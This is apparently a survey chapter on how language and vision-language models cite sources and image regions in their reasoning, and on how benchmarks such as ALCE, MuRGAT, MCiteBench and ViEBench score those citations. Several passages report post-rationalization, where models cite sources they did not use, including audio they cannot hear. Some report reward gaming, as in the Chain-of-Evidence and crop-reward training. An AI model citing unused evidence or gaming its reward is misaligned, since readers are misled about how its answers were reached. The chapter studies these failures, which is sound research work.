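CRUISE compares answers with and without retrieval and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. But the two answers are not independent, because the same model reads the same photo for both. If it misreads the fish's mouth as pointing up, it may answer "at the surface" both times. CRUISE's own test of the comparison used 104 questions, too few to establish how much it helps. With verification switched off, adding the comparison raised correct answers from 3.85% to 4.81% and lowered wrong ones from 0.96% to zero, a change of one question in each case.

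## What a citation on a reasoning step shows

A system with retrieval can cite a source after each claim, which saves the reader from repeating the search. But a model can write a citation marker without any support for the claim, so what a reader can conclude from a citation depends on what someone has checked about it.

### Five properties of a cited claim

Suppose a reasoning chain about the fish contains the step "Fish with a mouth on the underside of the head feed on the bottom [3]". Such a step can have five properties, and each can hold without the next:

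1. The source exists, but it may be irrelevant. Passage 3 is in the collection and deals with aquarium pumps.
2. The source is relevant, but it may not entail the claim. Passage 3 describes how mouth position varies among fish and never mentions feeding.
3. The source entails the claim, but the model may not have used it. Passage 3 contains the claim almost word for word, but the model knew it from training and would have written the same sentence without the passage.
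4. The model used the source, but the claim may be false. The model took the claim from passage 3, whose author overlooked exceptions such as sharks.
5. The claim is true. Only evidence beyond the citation can settle this.

The order is convenient, but a later property can hold when an earlier one doesn't. For example, a model can use a passage but misread it, and make a claim the passage doesn't entail. A true claim can also come with a citation to a passage that doesn't exist.

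The properties also need different checks. A program can look up whether a passage exists, and a person or a verifier can read it to judge relevance and entailment. To find out whether the model used the passage, someone has to change the model's input and see what happens to the answer, because reading the passage won't show this.

Some steps don't need their own source. Citing a passage for the final inference, "so this fish feeds on the bottom", would at best repeat the support for an earlier step, because no passage mentions this particular fish.

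### The "according to" test and its automatic version

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the third property a practical definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source is a paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release month, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age at the release, but the statement is still attributable because the listener can work it out from the dates.

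The statement must also be complete enough to judge. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged alone, so annotators use the context to fill in the name and the occasion before evaluating it. Reasoning chains contain many such sentences. For example, the step "It points down" makes sense only after an earlier step about the mouth.

People can sometimes dispute whether a source supports a statement. For example, a source might list the running times of three films, while the statement gives the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To connect the two, the listener must know which films belong to the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. AIS doesn't measure whether the statement is true or how good the source is, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave to other measures. It also doesn't measure whether the model used the source.

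The test also works for pictures. "According to this photo, the mouth points down" sounds right, but "According to this photo, the fish feeds on the bottom" does not.

AIS relied on human annotators. ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, was the first benchmark to evaluate cited text automatically. It is also limited to text. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes ALCE's three sets of questions: ambiguous factual questions, questions that call for an explanation a five-year-old could follow, and questions whose answer is a list. ALCE uses TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters trained to recognise entailment, as its judge.

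*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) summarises the two ways ALCE scores citations. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages fully support the output, and citation precision penalises irrelevant citations. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have citations that fully support them, and the fourth has none. Recall is then 3/4. If those three sentences have five citations in total and one contributes nothing, precision is 4/5. The combined F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 ÷ (0.75 + 0.8), or about 0.77.

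Recall and precision are both necessary, because a model could raise its recall by citing every passage after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. However, recall is a poor fit for reasoning chains, because a sentence without a citation lowers it even if the sentence is an inference that needs no outside source.

### Citations that the answer did not depend on

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a citation's correctness from what they call its faithfulness. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. Similarly, a reasoning chain can match the image without reflecting how the model got its answer.

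Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and one of its documents contains that exact sentence. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then found a document that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same text and citation number in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. It can also produce wrong citations, such as one to a document about Berlin's nightlife that contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't support the answer.

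Some systems write the whole answer first and then find sources for it. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because they cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. A model that writes citations together with its answer might cite faithfully, but nothing guarantees it.

They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens, added it to another document and ran the model again. Adding a phrase like "Emperor penguin" to an unrelated text does not make that text evidence for the answer, so the model should not cite it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had classed it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These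 rates cover only the 63–70% of new answers in which the original statement reappeared.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found much lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

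Planted words led the model to cite the text containing them for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates could be lower than 57% because of differences in the model, the length of the planted phrases or the scoring. The rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how often models post-rationalize.

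Khan and Bhuyan also ran the model without the planted words as a control. This matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting any citation of the document, planting the words lowered the citation rate for these documents from 100% to 79–90%. Without the control, the 79–90% would have looked like the success rate of the planting. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

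A citation that moves to the planted words is good evidence that surface wording influences which number the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the answer, because the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then written the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan mention another explanation. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the planting put the words in the cartoon passage, so citing that passage could count as following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

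They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on the web pages. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, a reward that ignores citations does not directly train a model to cite more faithfully.

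### Whether readers check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own through a website. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links from a web search for the answer, and others received random links from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

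People rated answers with citations higher, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. Five citations were no more convincing than one. People checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, and they trusted those answers less. They may check mainly when they already have doubts, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

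Even 9.8% probably overstates how carefully people checked, because the study counted hovering over a citation number to see the link's address as a check. Hardly anyone who sees only the address will notice that a source is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

The experiment shows that citations raise trust just by being present. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it does not show how often citations lead people to accept a false answer. It also used only text. Readers might check a photo more often because they can take it in at a glance, but checking a citation to twenty seconds of video takes longer than hovering over a link.

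### MuRGAT: citations to video and sound

Most of this research concerns text. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (ICML, 2026), Wan, Wang and colleagues tested citations within a chain of reasoning about video and sound. In their benchmark, MuRGAT, a model must reason in writing, choose an answer and cite the segment that supports each observation, as in "(audio, 0:42–0:46)". The questions come from WorldSense, which mainly requires recognising what happens in a video, and Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning, about educational videos with figures and graphs.

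The evaluation has three subtasks, each performed by a Gemini model:

1. Find the checkable sentences. These describe something a person could see or hear in the video. "Therefore, option B is correct" is an inference, so the evaluation ignores it.
2. Split each checkable sentence that has a citation into atomic facts, the smallest claims that someone can verify separately. "The music is lyrical and flowing" becomes two facts. The model also replaces pronouns with names, and each fact normally inherits all of its sentence's citations.
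3. Judge the citations. For each fact, the model decides whether the cited segments together fully support it, and which of them are relevant.

The score combines the results:

coverage = checkable sentences with a citation ÷ all checkable sentences

recall R = fully supported facts ÷ all facts

precision P = relevant fact–citation pairs ÷ all fact–citation pairs

MuRGAT-Score = coverage × attribution F1 (the F1 of P and R)

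The table lists four of the five checkable sentences in an invented answer about a video of a sturgeon. The other, "A diver swims past", has no citation.

| Sentence | Facts | Citations | Pairs | Supported facts | Relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish has whiskers. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The riverbed is sandy. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fish is long and grey. | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
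| The sturgeon eats a snail and weighs 40 kilograms. | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | – | 8 | 4 | 5 |

In the last sentence, the cited picture shows a fish eating a snail and the cited audio identifies the fish as a sturgeon, so the first fact needs both citations. Neither citation supports the stated weight. Coverage is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and precision is 5/8. Recall and precision give an attribution F1 of about 0.65, and the score is coverage times F1, 0.8 × 0.65, or about 0.52. If the score ignored coverage, a model could score well by citing only its safest sentence.

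MuRGAT solves the problem that ALCE's recall has with inference steps, but it leaves parts of the argument unchecked. The instructions to annotators exclude general knowledge as well as reasoning, so in the original fish example, the evaluation would check the direction of the mouth but not the claim that such fish feed on the bottom, or whether the conclusion follows. A chain with perfect citations and an absurd conclusion could therefore score 1.

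### Equal accuracy, different scores

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on 100 questions from each source. The table shows results on Video-MMMU, in percent, for some of these models when they had to cite while writing. The overall score is not exactly the product of the other columns, apparently because it is an average over individual responses.

| Model | Coverage | Attribution F1 | MuRGAT-Score | Answer accuracy |
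|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.2 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0 | 63.4 | 41.5 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 34.6 | 21.8 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 23.2 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 60.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same number of questions correctly, but their scores differ by 15 points. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models often answer from parametric knowledge and hallucinate the supporting citations. The other columns suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Gemini 3 Pro left more than a third of its checkable sentences without citations. The citations it did give were slightly better than those of Gemini 3 Flash. A reader would therefore have more to verify unaided, but would not find more false citations.

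The test also included models that process images but not sound, and they cited the audio anyway. Audio made up 31.6% of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations on Video-MMMU. The judge counted some of these models' audio citations as relevant, including 58.5% of those by Qwen3-VL-Instruct on WorldSense, perhaps because on-screen text or the visible action made the sound easy to guess. Since the models had no access to the audio, this is unusually clear evidence that a citation can be correct even when the model didn't use the source.

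Requiring citations had no consistent effect on accuracy. Wan and colleagues suggest that it slightly hurts on recognition tasks and often helps on reasoning tasks. Their largest example is Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which rose from 51.0% to 60.0% on Video-MMMU, but Molmo2 fell from 50.5% to 44.3% on the same questions. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy changed by +0.3 points on WorldSense and −0.2 on Video-MMMU, which does not support a general difference between the two kinds of task. For the Gemini 3 models, the changes were at most 1.4 points.

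More reasoning did not reliably improve citations either. On WorldSense, raising reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 69.7 to 64.4. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 45.6 at low effort to 51.7 at high effort, and its accuracy improved too.

### How far to trust the score

To validate the automatic evaluation, human annotators judged 80 responses from four models to just 20 questions. The automatic score had a correlation of 0.86 with the human score. Much of this comes from coverage, which had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall. The evaluation is therefore very reliable for checking whether a sentence has a citation, but only moderately reliable for checking whether the citation supports it.

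Automatic scores can also correlate highly with human scores and still be too high or too low. On the ten annotated Video-MMMU questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21.8 by human judgment. On the hundred other questions, they scored 41.8 and 41.5 by automatic evaluation. The ten questions may have been harder, but the automatic judge may also be too lenient with figures and graphs. Wan and colleagues reviewed 50 of its judgments and agreed with 47, which is some evidence against leniency.

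Not every failure in MuRGAT is an invented source, because annotators could be strict about timing. In one response, a model correctly quoted a singer introducing a song and cited 0:06. The singer's sentence lasted until 0:07, so the annotators counted the fact as unsupported. A reader who clicked on the citation would have heard the sentence begin and probably been satisfied.

### Three ways to produce citations

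A model can cite while it writes, add citations after it finishes the answer, or write a small program to find the evidence before it answers. Wan and colleagues compared all three methods.

Their programs use three operations. The first finds the moments in the video that match a description, the second describes a given moment, and the third combines these descriptions into an answer without access to the video. After each operation, the system checks that the evidence supports the output. In some versions, the model writes the times into the program instead of searching for them. The programs also come in two styles, one resembling ordinary code and one made up of steps that produce sentences. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense.

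| Method | MuRGAT-Score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Adding citations afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Code, model gives the times | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Code, program searches | 76.4 | 60.0 |
| Sentences, model gives the times | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Sentences, program searches | 74.2 | 58.6 |

Compared with citing while writing, the four programs scored an average of 9.6 points higher but were 7.4 points less accurate. Compared with adding citations afterwards, they scored only 4.8 points higher and were 8.2 points less accurate. Part of their gain may come from the check after each operation, which resembles the one used for scoring. In both styles, searching produced better citations than having the model supply the times.

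The loss of accuracy probably has several causes. One question was how often a high note appears in a piece of music. The correct answer was two, but a program that searched for high notes found too many candidates and counted them all. The final operation could not detect the error because it received only the descriptions.

Adding citations afterwards leaves the answer unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy. It improved the score of seven of the eight models on WorldSense, but on Video-MMMU it reduced the attribution F1 of all three Gemini models by 17 to 24 points. Wan and colleagues found that the models had often worked out a step from their own knowledge and then had to find something in the video to cite for it. In one example, the answer is that a circuit has reached a steady state, and the added citations include an unrelated introductory frame. Here post-rationalization produces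 citations that are wrong as well as unfaithful.

The program's last operation works only from the descriptions of the cited moments, so the answer is more likely to depend on them. That is an advantage if it matters that the model used the evidence, but the score doesn't capture it. The model could still answer from parametric knowledge, and an operation that misreads the video would still give it wrong information.

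### Supporting a sentence and answering the question

A model can also cite a source that supports everything it writes but is the wrong source for the question. *MCiteBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures support and choice of source separately. It contains 3,000 questions about 1,749 scientific papers. For each question, the model receives five paragraphs, figures or tables from the paper, only some of which are needed. "Locating" questions ask for a fact, such as which model scored higher. "Explanation" questions come from reviewers' comments on the papers, and the authors' replies identify the evidence.

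Citation F1 measures whether the cited items support what the model wrote. Source F1 compares the citations with the items the question requires, and exact match counts only answers that cite those items and no others. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the best model overall.

| Type of question | Citation F1 | Source F1 | Exact match | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating, one source | 91.45 | 85.74 | 69.45 | 90.45 |
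| Explanation, one source | 84.24 | 56.82 | 24.50 | 54.32 |
| Explanation, several sources | 89.19 | 67.56 | 21.27 | 56.60 |

On explanation questions with one source, most of GPT-4o's citations supported its sentences, but it cited exactly the right source only a quarter of the time. That figure is low partly because a long explanation fails the exact match if it includes one extra citation, even a valid one. This would explain why the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B scored higher on exact match, at 35.36, despite a citation F1 of only 58.46. An author's reply may also mention only one of several items that support it.

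A simpler test avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues gave the models a question and five items, and asked which item would help most in answering it. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time when the right item was text, 55% when it was a table and 52% when it was a figure. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other models they tested were also better with text, but all of them date from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since.

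Liu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful in Steps*, found that models cited images more accurately and completely when the input contained fewer irrelevant ones. Their system, QDRAG, presented at the AI conference AAAI, therefore tries to remove irrelevant images before the model answers.

Discarding passages that look irrelevant can remove needed evidence when a question has several steps. In one example, the system must find the hair colour of the actor who voices the girl mammoth in an *Ice Age* film. A photo of Keke Palmer looks irrelevant until the system knows that she is the actor. QDRAG splits the question into "Who is the voice artist?" and "What colour is that person's hair?", and inserts the first answer into the second question. It searches separately for each question and keeps only the most relevant results. Liu, Ru and colleagues trained the model to split questions well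 by rewarding splits that retrieved more of the necessary documents.

The table gives the percentage of answers whose cited sources supported them, on two sets of questions that require text and images. All the systems except Gemini 2.5 Pro use Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| System | MMQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 38.2 | 33.0 |
| Filtering without splitting the question | 48.1 | 39.0 |
| QDRAG, before training | 53.8 | 56.8 |
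| QDRAG, after training | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary retrieval | 68.4 | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement came from filtering the results and splitting the questions, and the training added only three or four points. The training included no questions that come with a photo, but the share of supported answers also rose on two benchmarks of such questions, from 59.6% to 72.9% on InfoSeek and from 18.5% to 33.8% on Encyclopedic VQA. Unlike MuRGAT's programs, the system did not reduce accuracy. On MMQA, the share of the expected answer's keywords that appeared in the model's answer rose from 42.4% to 49.2%.

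Liu, Ru and colleagues designed QDRAG partly to stop models from citing too much, but their citation score cannot show whether it does. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, checks only whether the cited sources together support the answer, so extra irrelevant citations do not lower the score. The score corresponds to ALCE's recall, with no equivalent of ALCE's precision, and it does not test whether the model used the sources.

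## Citing regions of the image

A model can cite a textbook passage for a general fact about fish, but for an observation such as "This fish's mouth points down" it has to cite a region of the photo, much as MuRGAT's citations point to a stretch of video. The region is usually given as a bounding box, a rectangle defined by four numbers. Some systems also crop the photo to this rectangle and give the crop back to the model or show it to the reader.

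Whoever checks a citation to a region of a photo has to interpret what the region shows, because it doesn't state a claim as a textbook passage does. A verifier can misread the region just as the first model did.

Some observations don't fit in one box. "The diver is to the left of the fish" needs two boxes. "There is no diver" depends on the entire photo, and a box around empty water shows only that there is no diver in that patch.

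### Scoring a box

The standard score compares the model's box with a reference box, usually drawn by a person, and is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Suppose the reference box around the fish's head is 100 × 100 pixels, and the model draws a box the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low. The overlap is 80 × 80, or 6,400 pixels. Together the boxes cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600 pixels, so the IoU is 6,400 ÷ 13,600, or 0.47. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this box counts as wrong even though it contains most of the head. A 150 × 150 box around the whole head also fails, with an IoU of 10,000 ÷ 22,500, or 0.44, though a reader might well prefer it because it shows some of the surroundings.

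IoU is especially strict about small details. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore used a different score for ViEBench, a benchmark of 200 questions where the evidence takes up less than 0.7% of the image on average. They divide the overlap by the area of each box separately, the reference box and the model's box, and keep the higher result. The 150 × 150 box would get a perfect score of 1, but so would a box around the entire image.

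### A good box with a wrong description

All these scores measure only where the box is. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, show a caption that mentions two elephants and gives a box for each. One box is in the right place, but the animal in it is a rhinoceros. Another caption has a well-placed box around an apple that it wrongly calls peeled. Conversely, in *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark where models look for errors in captions, some predictions correctly identify the erroneous phrase but place the box imprecisely.

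ViEBench counts these combinations. The table shows the percentages for three models that can zoom in on parts of a picture, based on the 100 questions that require both perception and reasoning.

| Model | Region and answer right | Only region right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 27 | 13 | 33 | 27 |
| Mini-o3 | 47 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56 | 13 | 17 | 15 |

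Mini-o3 found the right region most often, but then gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. More than half of DeepEyes's right answers came with a wrong region. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. But DeepEyes also received the whole image, so it may have found the detail there.

A model's answer may hardly depend on the image region it crops. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tested two models that zoom in on images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photos. Replacing the crops with wrong regions lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, while inserting errors into the written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. GPT-4o judged that the crops supported the answer in 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. The researchers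 blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops but not for choosing useful ones.

### Grounded Chain-of-Thought

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained models to give a bounding box with each perception step. One question is about the colour of the plate held by the woman beside the man. The reasoning chain locates the man, then the woman, then the plate, and concludes that the plate is white.

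The examples come from Visual Genome, a collection of photos with labelled objects and relations. A program follows the relations from one object to the next, such as from man to woman to plate, and a language model turns the path into a question. This produced 23,028 examples for training and 994 for testing. Wu and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary examples in LLaVA's training data with an equal number of the new ones, then trained the model from scratch.

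They scored answers, boxes (with an IoU above 0.5 counting as right) and the consistency between the two:

consistency = both right ÷ (both right + only answer right + only box right)

| Model | Answer right | Box right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, trained with boxes | 74.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 70.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-13B, trained with boxes | 76.4 | 67.1 | 61.8 |
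| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 |

The training clearly taught LLaVA to place boxes. Answers also improved by 4.5 and 5.8 points, but this may be because the test questions came from the same process as the training questions. The study didn't include a model trained on the same questions without boxes, so the boxes' contribution to the improvement is unknown.

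Wu and colleagues take the higher consistency as evidence that the answers now rest more on what the model sees, but the score also rises whenever boxes become more accurate. If right boxes and right answers were unrelated, the trained LLaVA-7B would still score about 52%, compared with its actual 58.1%. Most of that difference comes from questions that ask what an object is, where the score is 61.3% and chance agreement would give 45%. For questions that ask whether a description is correct, the score is no higher than chance agreement would give.

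The scores also depend on the prompt. The untrained models in the table answered first and then gave a box. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to give the box first, its box accuracy rose to 75.4%, but its answer accuracy fell to 9.6%, probably because it often gave a box without a proper answer.

### VGR: adding the region's contents

A model trained on Grounded Chain-of-Thought writes a region's coordinates but receives no image data in return. In *VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), when the model writes a region's coordinates, the system takes the visual tokens for that region from a stored, detailed version of the image and inserts them into the reasoning chain. RIV-CoT does something similar for driving questions, but encodes a new crop each time.

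To create training data, Wang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter VLM write reasoning chains with boxes for existing questions. Checks then removed examples with a faulty format, a wrong answer or a crop that didn't match its label. Only 14% passed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on those examples, and 40% of its output passed, which made it practical to collect 158,100 examples. Some of the chains are post-rationalizations, because the pipeline replaced inaccurate answers with the correct ones and revised the reasoning to fit.

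Ordinary training treats coordinates as text, so it doesn't directly penalise a box more for being further from the right place. VGR adds a loss that grows with the distance between the predicted and correct boxes and shrinks with their overlap. The loss also grows with the empty space between boxes that don't touch, since their overlap is zero however far apart they are. Adding this loss raised accuracy on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, from 65.5% to 67.7%.

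VGR improved on its base model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, by an average of 4.3 points over eight benchmarks. A version trained to reason without image regions improved by 3.5 points, about four fifths as much. On POPE, the only hallucination test among the eight, the base model scored 87.8%, the version without regions 87.5% and VGR 88.2%.

Regions may help more with small details. On V* Bench, VGR scored 67.7% and the base model scored 56.4%. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the regions from the effect of the reasoning, and it seems to compare a version of VGR that uses 3,024 visual tokens with a base model that uses 864.

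VGR also became slightly better at placing boxes. On three tests that ask for a box around a described object, its accuracy rose from 85% to 88%, from 82% to 84% and from 77% to 78%. For the boxes in VGR's reasoning chains, Wang and colleagues report only that 97.5–98.9% had valid coordinates, which doesn't mean they were in the right place.

### Chain-of-Evidence: regions of a page

Evidence in a scanned document is both text and a region of an image. *Look as You Think* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a format called Chain-of-Evidence, in which each step that refers to the document cites a page number and a box on that page. In one example, the question is how many patients took part in a study. The steps lead from the relevant section to a table that lists 204 men and 27 women, which add up to 231. The final box encloses those two numbers because the total isn't in that row.

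Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first examples. People corrected the boxes and kept about 30% of the examples, which Liu and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer, a final box with an IoU above 0.5, the right format and steps that match their image crops. An embedding model checks the match by comparing each step's text with its crop. Every pair must reach a similarity of 0.3, and the boxes must not overlap too much, because otherwise Qwen tends to reuse large boxes. Qwen gets the reward for matching steps only if its answer is good enough.

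The table shows results for questions about Wikipedia pages, where the model also had to find the right page among three. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Answer right | Final box right | Steps match their crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| All rewards | 64.5 | 38.0 | 71.8 |
| Without the step reward | 61.8 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Without any reward for answers or final boxes | 31.7 | 22.5 | 81.7 |

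The model whose steps matched their crops best gave the worst answers. It had evidently learned to write steps that resemble their crops, whether or not those steps helped answer the question. The match is also a weak test of whether a crop supports a step, since a step that misreports a number in a table could still match a crop of that table. Because the same measure served as a reward in training, the rise from 12.5% to 71.8% probably overstates how much the citations improved.

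Citing boxes can also lower accuracy if the model hasn't learned how. With a single Wikipedia page, the untrained model got 67.7% of answers right when it answered without citing boxes, but 60.4% when it had to cite them. Training raised the accuracy with citations to 73.6%.

### Asking for a closer look

A model can also select a region of an image to get more evidence. In *V-Retrver* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fast search finds up to 50 candidates, which may be images, and a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reranks them. While it reasons, the model can select a few images to compare or zoom in on part of one. This helps when, for instance, two candidates show the same kind of dress and differ only in a detail.

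On four retrieval tasks, the original model's average recall was 47.2%. Giving it the tools without training lowered this to 45.8%. Reinforcement learning without the tools raised it to 61.8%, and the full system reached 67.2%, so the tools contributed 5.4 points of the 20-point gain. Recall measures whether the system found the right item. Chen and colleagues did not measure hallucinations or whether the model zoomed in on the right place. Their reward includes a bonus for using a tool when the correct item comes first, regardless of what the model looked at.

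*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found a similar division for models that crop and zoom. Most of the improvement came from the model getting better without the tool. Training mainly reduced the harm from using the tool and did little to increase the benefit.

Training can reward the content of a crop directly. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, the model earned a reward if another VLM could answer the question from its crops alone, and more if the crops were small. Without the size condition, some crops grew to include the entire image. The full reward raised the share of V* Bench answers supported by the crops to 61%, compared with 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. However, better crops did not consistently make answers more accurate.

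### Do boxes reduce hallucination?

By 2023, several developers had suggested that training a model to locate objects makes it hallucinate less. This is plausible, because a model that has to give a microwave's location might be less likely to describe one that isn't there. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš objected that the evidence came mainly from yes-or-no tests such as POPE, which may not predict how much a model hallucinates when it writes freely. They also objected that the tests used MSCOCO photos, which most VLMs have seen in training.

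They trained models based on three language models, with and without two additional tasks: matching descriptions to boxes, and writing captions that contain boxes. The models then wrote ordinary captions for MSCOCO and for Objects365, which has 365 object categories and was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, as measured by a version of CHAIR that matches words by meaning.

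| Language model | MSCOCO, no boxes in training | MSCOCO, boxes in training | Objects365, no boxes in training | Objects365, boxes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.84 | 3.63 | 14.51 | 12.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.28 | 3.68 | 12.99 | 12.27 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 | 12.44 | 12.60 |
| Vicuna 7B, different connector | 4.73 | 5.15 | 15.82 | 16.68 |

Llama-3 improved noticeably on Objects365, but the four-model average fell only from 13.9% to 13.5%, and on MSCOCO it rose slightly. A second measure, which splits captions into facts and has another model check them, also changed little. POPE scores rose in some settings and fell in others.

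Having the models write boxes in the caption itself helped a little. On Objects365, the hallucination rate fell by 1.1 points on average. The captions' coverage of objects in the picture also fell by 3 percentage points, so the models may simply have left out some objects they were unsure of.

Geigle and colleagues used small models with limited training, and they acknowledge that an effect might appear at a larger scale. They also tested captions, not reasoning chains. A survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), reports both the original claim and their result, and calls for more research. *PostAlign* (2025) found that adding boxes and outlines of objects improved results, but it tested hallucination with POPE and HaloQuest, which both consist of questions. VGR's small gain on POPE has the same limitation. The objection about free descriptions of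 unfamiliar images therefore remains unanswered, and there is no good evidence that boxes alone make a model hallucinate much less.

### What a box adds for a person

Even if the error rate stays the same, boxes can make errors easier to find. On ViEBench's perception questions, the evidence takes up 0.32% of the picture on average. In a photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels, that is a square about 163 pixels wide, which could take a while to find without a box.

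Boxes are particularly useful for catching invented objects. One of the models in the study by Geigle and colleagues described a woman who wasn't in the painting and drew a box for her. A reader can look inside the box and see that the claim is wrong, instead of having to search the whole painting for her. The rhinoceros is just as easy to check by looking inside the box.

Citing a region of the image helps only if readers check it. Ding and colleagues found that citations to web pages raised trust even when the links were random, and that few people checked them. Boxes drawn on an image might have the same effect, although they take less effort to check than a web page. None of the studies of boxes measured whether readers catch more errors with them.

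A tight crop can mislead even a reader who checks it, because it leaves out the surroundings. For example, a crop of the fish's head may show the mouth on the lower side, while the whole photo shows that the fish is swimming upside down. Showing the crop alongside the full image is therefore safer.

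## Verifiers and what is done with their verdicts

Readers rarely check citations themselves, so many systems use a verifier to do it. Verifiers differ in what input they receive, what they check and how systems use their verdicts.

Some verifiers see only the reasoning chain. Others also receive the retrieved text, or the image, without which they cannot check perception steps.

The verifier may judge a whole answer, a step or a single claim. Rejecting the claim "the mouth points up" shows where the error is, which rejecting the whole answer, "at the surface", would not. After a rejection, the system can discard the answer, choose another candidate, have the model rewrite the faulty part, or search for more evidence, as CaVe-VLM-CoT does.

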